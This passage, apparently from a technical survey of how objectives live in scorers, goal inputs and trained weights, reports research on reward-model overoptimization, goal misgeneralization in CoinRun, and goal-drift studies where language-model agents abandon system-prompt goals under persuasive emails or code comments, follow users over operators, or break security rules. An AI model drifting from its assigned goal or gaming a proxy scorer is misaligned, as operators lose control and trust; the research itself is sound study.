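They proved that V can't change direction more often than Q does. Khalaf and colleagues had earlier claimed something stronger, that quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality. That claim is too general. Suppose answers have an average quality of 0.5 in the bottom 90% of scores, 1 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. The formula then gives:

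| Draws | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

As the number of draws, n, increases, quality rises, collapses and then recovers. Real reward models may seldom be this erratic. But an operator who tested up to 50 draws would see no sign of the collapse, because the top 0.1% of scores hardly affects the result until n reaches the hundreds. An operator who tested only 10,000 draws might discard a useful scorer.

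How much selection a reward model can support also depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for an idealized case in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is no more than

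σ √( 2 min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant. In this model the data say nothing about any other answer, so the best a system can do is find the best one the comparisons covered.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slowly. With σ at 1 and K large, a thousandfold increase in data, from a pM of a thousand to a million, raises the limit by 38%, from about 3.9 to 5.4. If K is already above the logarithm, allowing more KL divergence does not raise the limit and makes overoptimization more likely.

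Real reward models generalize to answers they have never seen, which the idealized model allows only through p. The pattern still held in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights answers by their reward.

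### How often it happens, and remedies

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a program can check, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as average. The other six combinations all involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

For one of the six, quality peaked at two draws and fell by 5.9 points at 32. Three others lowered quality from the second draw onward, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32. One of those was Nemotron-340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size didn't prevent the problem. The study drew only 32 answers per prompt, so the other 59 might still fail at larger n.

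In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much worse results when they sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with OASST, a reward model that had beaten two others of similar size. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

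Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any unusual answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. On an answer unlike those, the prediction tends to be poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K answers, then tested it on all three sets. These are the accuracies at 512 draws:

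| Test set | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. This worked best on the two harder sets, so the reward model made results worse there even after the correction. On GSM8K, using the reward model with the penalty scored less than a point higher than using the penalty alone.

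Formatting may account for part of the gain. The instructions asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it didn't follow this format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. A simple format check might have caught some of the same errors, though it couldn't tell a wrong answer in the right format from a correct one.

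The penalty also works only if the small network isn't too good at predicting the reward model's activity. Larger versions predicted it more accurately but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they could also predict it for strange answers.

Another approach is to select less aggressively. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where more selection stops helping. It can set n in best-of-n, or how strongly soft best-of-n favours high scores. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

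The researchers also trained proxies on a larger reward model's choices, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where overoptimization occurred, tuning found the point where the true score peaked. Where the proxy was consistently wrong, the best setting was to ignore it. HedgeTune's weakness is that someone has to supply true scores for the sample, perhaps from a judge too expensive to run on every question. Finding one turning point also isn't enough if the true score has several.

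Gui and colleagues use true scores in a simpler way. They check the top-scoring answers on half the prompts, and if those are worse than average, they cap n for that task and reward model. The cap raised accuracy on the other half of the prompts by 9.2 points for the six bad combinations of task and reward model. Soft selection did equally well. Their measure and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a cap would help, so existing tests of reward models may already catch many of these failures.

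### Changing the scorer without changing the policy

The sentiment experiments allow a comparison in which one classifier serves as the reward in training, as the scorer at run time, as both, or as neither. Liu and colleagues report these rates of positive continuations:

| | No scorer at run time | Best-of-50 ranked by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 22.6% | 37.3% |
| After PPO | 52.4% | 72.2% |

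Training on the classifier with PPO raised the success rate by 30 points, and the trained policy kept that gain without the classifier. Consulting the classifier at run time added another 20 points, which would last only while the classifier was in use. Fifty draws from the untrained model did worse than one draw from the trained model.

Changing a scorer also changes a system's behavior immediately. Adding the caution penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 10 points at 512 draws, without changing the model's weights. Replacing the critic with the reward model in the sentiment search lowered success by 6 points. By the alter test, the scorers in these systems work as objectives.

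Changing a reward model's input can make accuracy fall as more answers are drawn. Gui and colleagues gave a reward model called Tulu the same 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem in different formats. With both the question and the answer as input, accuracy peaked at 64 draws and barely fell after that, but with only the answer, it peaked at 4 draws and was 6 points lower by 256. The missing question may not fully explain the drop, because removing it also changed the input's layout, and there was no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the layout.

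These changes mostly made a scorer better or worse at the same task. A more demanding test would change the task, for instance by attaching the critic trained for negative sentiment to the policy trained for positive sentiment. If the text turned negative, the run-time scorer would have overridden the training objective. How far the scorer could shift the text would depend on how often the policy still proposed negative words.

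That possibility is also a security problem. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who tampered with a critic could lead a policy to write harmful text that it wouldn't produce on its own. Checking the policy's weights wouldn't reveal the tampering.

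## Changing the goal a policy is given as input

Most trained policies run without a scorer, so an operator cannot change their goal by swapping one. If a policy is goal-conditioned, the operator can instead change the goal it is given as input, but this works only if the policy has been trained to use that input. The meaning of the input depends on the training method.

### Learning from missed goals

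In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value functions, which take a goal as input along with the state. An ordinary Q-function estimates the return under one fixed reward function, while a universal one, Q(s, a, g), estimates it under the reward function for goal g. One network can then rate actions for many goals.

Such a network needs examples of success, which can be very rare. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of switches. The agent flips one switch at a time and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion possible patterns, so an agent that flips them at random will almost never get any reward but −1.

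The remedy is to treat the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose four switches start off (0000) and the target is 1011. The agent flips the first switch, then the second, and the episode ends at 1100. Both steps earned −1. The training procedure stores these steps, then stores them again with 1100 as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The first flip still gets −1, but the second now gets 0 because it reached 1100, so the failed attempt at 1011 also serves as a correct example of how to reach 1100.

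This relabelling is sound because the goal affects which switch the agent chooses, but not what happens when it flips one. It requires a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can use experience gathered while pursuing a different goal. DQN solved rows of up to 13 switches without relabelling and easily solved rows of up to 50 with it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to move objects to requested positions, and the policies worked on a physical arm too. In the box-pushing task, the objective is split among three places. The input gives the target as three coordinates. A rule used only in training checks whether the box is close enough to the target. The weights make the policy move the box there rather than the gripper, since the coordinates don't specify which should go there. If the training rule had checked the gripper's position, the policy would have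 learned to move the gripper to the same coordinates instead. An operator can therefore choose any target position, but can't change what counts as reaching it.

### Asking for a return

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a desired return as input. The network learns from recorded episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. At run time, an operator asks for a high return.

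*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the run-time procedure. The policy chooses an action given the target return, the program subtracts the reward received from that target, and the policy chooses its next action given what remains. After training, the system uses real rewards only to update the target, and no component compares actions by the reward they would bring.

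A policy trained this way copies the actions that came before a high return, even when the return was due to luck. Suppose the recorded agent chose equally often between a safe option that always pays 50 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Every episode that returned 100 was a gamble, so a policy given 100 as its target return always gambles, and earns 10 on average. With a target of 50, the same policy takes the safe option and earns 50. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because only gambles return 100.

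Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a policy given such a request consistently delivers the requested outcome only if knowing that outcome doesn't change the odds of the chance events along the way. A request for 100 is unreliable because knowing that a gamble returned 100 raises the probability that it won from 0.1 to 1, whereas knowing that the safe option returned 50 doesn't change any odds. The theorem also covers policies that learn by imitation to reach a requested final state, if chance affects where an episode ends.

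Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups in such a way that an episode's group doesn't help predict its chance events. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example, every gamble would be labelled 10 and every safe choice 50, so asking for the highest available figure would get the safe option. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a return-conditioned policy and with CQL, which learns a value function from recorded data. The best possible average score is 1 in each game:

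| Game | Return as input | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between the goal the policy is given and the measure used to evaluate it. If success means a return of 100, gambling is the right choice because the safe option can never succeed. The policy looks bad only because it is judged by its average return.

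When the two do match, imitating successes improves the policy, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the recorded agent chose them equally often. The better action accounts for about 55% of the successes (0.6/1.1), so the new policy chooses it about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

### Asking for a positive advantage

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a related input in a policy for robot arms, which takes in camera images and a written instruction. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, in which people first mark each recorded attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain before success, and it gives very low values to attempts that will fail.

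The value function then estimates the advantage of each recorded action. If the estimate is above a threshold for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive"; otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". Corrections by human operators are always labeled positive. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and this label.

At run time, the label is always positive, and the policy chooses its actions without needing the value function. The policy hasn't yet produced an action whose advantage could be measured, so the label works as a request for the kind of action that the value function rated highly in training.

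A yes-or-no label is less affected by luck than a target return. In the gambling example, the average return is 30, so a winning gamble has an advantage of 70, a losing one −30 and the safe option 20. If every advantage above zero is labeled positive, the positive examples contain ten safe choices for each winning gamble. A policy asked for a positive advantage then takes the safe option 91% of the time and earns about 46 on average. Luck still affects the label, because it comes from a single outcome, but a win of 100 counts no more than a reliable 50.

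The full training method more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. It also clearly beat a version of PPO trained on the same robot data. The training included human corrections and new practice on the robot, so the label doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The company's next policy, *π0.7*, takes several such labels. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, they always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. A version without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison, which shows that the labels help the policy use recordings of mixed quality. A more direct alter test would ask the same weights for quality 1 and see whether the robot got clumsier.

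Other models can generate this policy's goals while it runs. A language model may choose the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door, and an image model may generate a picture of how the scene should soon look. The system updates the picture when the subtask changes, or after four seconds. These goals are inputs to the policy that moves the arms, but they come from inside the robot's own software. To find out why the robot is opening the fridge, an engineer would have to examine the model that chose the subtask.

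### Turning a reward function into an input

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body and can take a whole reward function as its input. Meta Motivo is built with a forward-backward model, which learns two kinds of vector (lists of numbers). The backward vector b(s) represents state s as a possible destination. The forward vector f(s, a, z) represents where the agent will probably go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for input z.

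Multiplying f by b(s′) estimates how much time the agent will spend in s′, relative to how common that state is in the training data. Later time counts for less, as later rewards do. A return adds up the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, so the model can estimate returns for a reward function it never trained on:

z = average of r(s) b(s) over a sample of states

Q(s, a) = f(s, a, z) · z

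Training adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high f · z, for many values of z. To set a new task, an operator supplies rewards for a sample of states, and the program calculates z from them. The policy then takes z as an extra input, and its weights stay the same.

In the three-door example, suppose the backward vectors for doors A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Prizes of 1, 5 and 3 give z = (1, 5, 3)/3. If C's prize rises to 9, z becomes (1, 5, 9)/3, and a well-trained policy goes to C. The operator supplies only the new prizes and doesn't have to work out which door is now best. The operator can also set z to b(s) to have the policy reach a single state s, or to the average of b(s) over a recording of a movement to have the policy imitate it.

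In theory, sufficiently long vectors and complete training data would give the best policy for any such reward function. The vectors used in practice have limited length, so the model loses some distinctions. If doors A and C had the same backward vector, swapping their prizes would leave z unchanged, and the policy would behave as before.

Meta Motivo's training also has a second objective that operators can't switch off. A network learns to distinguish the model's movements from recordings of real people, and a critic trained on its judgements helps to update the policy. The policy's training maximizes

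f(s, a, z) · z + αQ_human(s, a, z)

where Q_human is that critic's estimate and α sets how much human-like movement counts. An operator chooses z, but α did its work during training. The policy therefore carries a preference for human-like movement in its weights, whatever reward function it receives.

### Prompts as goals

A prompt can likewise give a language model its goal. In training, the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as the answer y, so the model learns to answer different prompts differently. In many products, the operator sets the overall goal in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

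A policy controlling a robot arm receives its target coordinates in a separate part of the input. A language model receives its goal in the same stream of text as users' messages, documents and a record of its own actions, any of which can suggest a different goal.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested this by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No available stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but never directly instructed it to change. The drift score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with an undisturbed run.

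When the prompt just stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. With emissions as the goal, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Training may have given the models a preference for lower emissions, but the messages arguing for lower emissions may also have been more persuasive. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one significantly reduced drift in every case, so drift can come partly from how the prompt words the goal.

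In another experiment, the prompt told the agents to pursue profit for a time and then go back to minimizing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks afterwards in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the ones that no longer fit the goal.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the text between the prompt and the later decisions. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main problem. When they replaced only the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They concluded that the agents were partly continuing the pattern of their own earlier replies, though most of the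 supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

Most newer models withstood the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models returned to the stated goal.

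Menon and colleagues also ran a nearly clean alter test. They had an agent trade for 15 steps with profit as its goal, then edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal for another 10. The weights and the record of earlier trades stayed the same. In a separate test, they put a profit goal in the system prompt and a low-emissions goal in a user message.

| Model | Switched after the system prompt changed? | Followed when the two disagreed |
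|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Reliably | System prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reliably | Mostly the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently failed | System prompt, but less reliably than the GPT models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Consistently failed | Mostly the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Usually | System prompt more often than without the reasoning |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched goals when it reasoned at length first, so it was probably able to pick low-emission stocks even when it failed to switch without that reasoning. It may have missed the edit to its prompt, or given more weight to its record of seeking profit. The test also included messages arguing against whichever goal was in force, so the edited prompt wasn't the only influence on the second phase.

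Gemini's results show that following a new goal and following the right person's goal are different skills. It changed its behavior when the system prompt changed, but also when a user contradicted the system prompt. An operator who tested only changes to the system prompt would not find out how easily a user could redirect the agent.

### When the stated goal conflicts with training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that either supported or opposed values such as privacy and security. For example, one rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the source code for easier testing, and its counterpart prohibited this. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks, with arguments against its rule placed in the code comments.

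GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over repeated security checks, and by the ninth task it broke that rule in every run. It drifted very little when it was told to favour security and given comments in favour of speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly one-sided about passwords and privacy. Unlike both, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule protecting privacy when given comments that the full data was more useful.

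Trained values may plausibly explain the one-sidedness, but the comments weren't equally forceful. One comment in favour of privacy claimed that auditors had found a critical problem and that the company could face major fines, while one on the other side said that removing personal details had reduced accuracy. Even an agent with no preference for privacy might infer that its operator would rather avoid a fine. Without such comments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the rule against anonymizing data, so any trained preference for privacy wasn't enough by itself to override the stated goal.

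Instructions can also conflict with habit in robots, where values are less likely to be involved. In Physical Intelligence's recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the reverse, and it performed this task much better than the company's earlier policies.

Those earlier policies ignored the instruction because training didn't reward them for using it. A goal input can control behaviour only to the extent that it helps predict actions during training. If every recording of a dirty table comes with the same instruction, the policy can predict the robot's actions from the camera image alone. Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by pairing the same movements with different goals.

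When an experimenter changes only the goal and the behaviour changes to match, the input is working as an objective, and the weights contain the skills for both goals. But the policy may not be comparing outcomes, since a program with one fixed routine for "profit" and another for "emissions" would also pass Menon and colleagues' test. Reversing the table-clearing task is better evidence of flexibility because the robots had no recordings of the reversed task. Even so, π0.7 could have combined familiar movements without estimating how good the result would be.

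A successful swap also can't rule out another objective in the weights that is compatible with both goals. Meta Motivo, for example, can switch from walking to crouching while keeping its preference for human-like movement. An experimenter has to request something that conflicts with such a preference to expose it, such as an efficient but very unnatural gait.

If the policy then fails, the cause may be the preference, but it may also be a lack of skill or a misunderstanding of the request. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini kept some unsuitable stocks when its prompt didn't specify that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to be used for the goal. With that instruction added, the model consistently followed the goal, so its apparent reluctance was probably a misunderstanding.

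## What remains of the objective in a trained policy

A policy that runs without its reward function or critic might still have an objective in its weights. Researchers have looked for one by testing policies in altered settings, by decoding quantities such as expected reward from a network's activations (the numbers its layers produce as it runs), and by changing those activations. Behaviour in a new setting can rule out some objectives, but it can't show that the network represents any. Decoding shows that the network contains certain information, but not whether that information affects its behaviour. Changing the activations gives the strongest evidence because it tests whether altering something inside the policy changes what the policy does.

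### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward only for reaching the coin. They then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it was in the way.

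Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization: a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin. But in training, reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level, so a policy pursuing either goal received the same reward. The result fits Turner's argument that training favours whatever correlates with reward.

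Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly better than the 55.50% for a crude program that picks at random among moves to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Koch and colleagues scored their tests differently, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

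Armstrong and colleagues were also promoting their own proprietary method, which finds two reward functions that fit the training levels, one that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the right-hand end. A person then chooses between them. After further training on the coin reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's choice supplied the information the original levels lacked, but it changed the agent's behaviour only through retraining.

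A little variety in the original training also helps. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The agents ignored the coin less often as this share rose, and even 2% made a large difference. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

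In another game, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had helped the agent earn reward in training, and it kept collecting them when more keys no longer helped.

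Koch and colleagues count something as a behavioural objective if it helps predict what the agent does. The rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way" would predict much the same behaviour as the goal of reaching the end of the level, so these results don't show that the CoinRun agent represents "the end of the level" and compares outcomes against it. Koch and colleagues also say they haven't demonstrated learned optimization, in which a network runs its own search for high-scoring options.

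They also tried a formal test on a small grid. For any path, they calculated how likely a goal-seeking agent would be to produce it, and how likely a "device" would be, meaning a fixed set of responses to whatever lies directly ahead. The test gave a path to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave a path that wandered until it hit one memorized route about 7%. But this definition of a device is narrow. A policy that looks up one stored action for each square of the grid could also reach the goal's old location, and the test would classify it as an agent.

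### When the policy and the critic disagree

The CoinRun agent's critic had also misgeneralized, in favour of the end wall. Koch and colleagues checked its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. A policy directed at the states its critic rated most highly would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through.

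The saved critic is therefore a poor guide to the policy, even though its estimates trained the policy. An engineer who looked up the states the critic rates highest would wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall. Training levels had nothing beyond the wall, so both networks were extrapolating, and they may agree much better on ordinary levels. But on ordinary levels, an agent that seeks the coin behaves like one that seeks the wall.

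### What a critic leaves in shared layers

A critic can affect the policy more directly when the two share layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the shared layers the trunk and the separate outputs for actions and values the heads.

A tiny network illustrates the effect. Its trunk multiplies the input x by one weight w to give a feature h. The policy gives jumping a score of 2h and walking a score of 0, and the critic's estimate is simply h. With x and w both at 1, the softmax formula gives jumping a probability of 88%, and the critic's estimate is 1. Suppose the critic's target is 2. Its squared error is (h − 2)², whose slope with respect to w is

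2(h − 2)x = −2

A step of size 0.1 against that slope raises w to 1.2. The critic's estimate improves to 1.2, and the probability of jumping rises to 92%, although the policy's loss contributed nothing to the update. Deleting the critic's head afterwards leaves the probability at 92%.

In real training, the policy's loss changes the same weights at the same time and can undo such shifts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the trunk may become good at predicting value but poor at improving the policy. If the policy's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

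Silver and colleagues measured the trade-off in Go. They trained networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, some with separate policy and value networks and some with a single network for both. Combining them made move predictions for professional games slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error in the value estimates and added about 600 Elo points when the program played with search. A lead of that size corresponds to an expected score of about 97%. Part of the gain came from faster computation, but they consider the common representation that serves both purposes more important. Because the search used the value estimates as well as the policy, the gain doesn't show that the policy improved by itself.

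For agents that act without search, the evidence favours separate actor and critic networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that a PPO agent with separate networks outperformed one with a shared trunk and four times as many parameters. They tested the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun.

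Their explanation is that a policy and a critic need different information. Suppose an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The policy only needs to detect whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left, because more parts mean more reward to come. A policy given only the critic's information couldn't tell good parts from bad, so its best option would be to reject everything.

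After separation, the two trained networks did specialize. Garcin and colleagues measured how much information each contained, compared with a shared trunk:

| Information about | Separate policy network | Separate critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
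| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

In the second row, the separate policy network contained more information about value than the shared trunk did, although it received no training signal from the critic's loss. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data. The critic's estimates are used to compute the advantages, which steer the policy towards situations whose observations contain more information about value. The policy network did not extract a significantly larger share of the available information. A researcher who found value information in that network might therefore conclude that it had learned to estimate returns, when the game's screen just contained more of that information than before.

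Value information can still help a policy. Phasic policy gradient, another algorithm in the study, periodically trains the policy network to predict values, which improves performance when the batches of experience are large and varied.

### Why decoding isn't enough

To decode a quantity, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but it may have just passed through from the input. Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input helps check for this.

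Even information that the network itself computes may play no part in choosing the action. In the CoinRun agent, the policy and critic share a trunk. The critic's head works like a probe on that trunk, decoding a value estimate that peaks at the wall. The policy's head receives the same features but sends the agent through the wall. Anyone who decoded that estimate and took it for the policy's objective would be wrong.

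An outsider can calculate an implicit reward for practically any policy, so being able to calculate one is weak evidence that the network uses it. Testing whether a network uses a quantity requires altering that quantity inside the network and checking whether the network's behavior changes.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a good game for studying planning because a player who pushes a box into the wrong place often can't get it out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, and it updates that memory three times before each move.

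In each layer, the network's memory holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent had moved.

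When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour more closely with each internal update. In some examples, the network first produced a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one that did.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They took the direction in the network's activations that the probe had learned to associate with "never" and added it at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the one for a step that way. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. These are the success rates:

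| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked nearly a third of the time in most cases, and their success varied widely, so some of the effect may come from merely disturbing the squares on the short route. The trained probes still did much better in every case. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and reflected versions of 25 designs, which limits the variety of the sample.

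This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because the researchers predicted a specific and unusual behaviour, and the agent carried it out and solved the puzzle.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that was also trained without a model of the game. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory. Its weights then extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one move at a time. At an obstacle, the network inserts a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases the last few moves, so another path can replace it.

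### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program in the AlphaZero style. Its policy network can choose moves without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that this network looks ahead internally. The researchers used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

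One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the network on two versions of a position, copied the activations for one square from one run into the other, and measured how much the odds of the correct move changed. Patching squares that pieces would reach later in the best line had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. The researchers also disabled some of the attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares.

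The paper acknowledges that it follows one line of play at a time and doesn't test whether Leela compares several, which would be closer to search. It also acknowledges that look-ahead could matter less in ordinary positions than in the puzzles it uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences of moves, though how far it does so depends heavily on the position.

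Looking ahead to a good move doesn't guarantee that the network will play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles, where the network has the correct move partway through its computation but doesn't choose it in the end. The paper examines whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden, and concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". Someone who predicted the network's moves from its look-ahead alone would be wrong on these puzzles.

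### From a plan to an objective

The Sokoban experiments changed the agent's plans, which are sequences of actions, but did not change any score it might give to outcomes. A trial counted as a success only if the agent put every box on a target, even when it took a longer route.

The network could make such plans without scoring any outcome. The board it receives marks the targets, so weights that draw paths between boxes and targets, and erase blocked ones, would be enough to produce many of the plans the probes found. The negative values at obstacles are the nearest thing to a score in Taufeeque and colleagues' description, but they mark a path as impossible rather than rate one reachable result above another.

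Bush and colleagues argue that their agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. In one example, the network switches a box from one target to another, which suggests that something in it favours the second arrangement. But their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is a collection of examples, which they describe as suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence that plans steer the agent.

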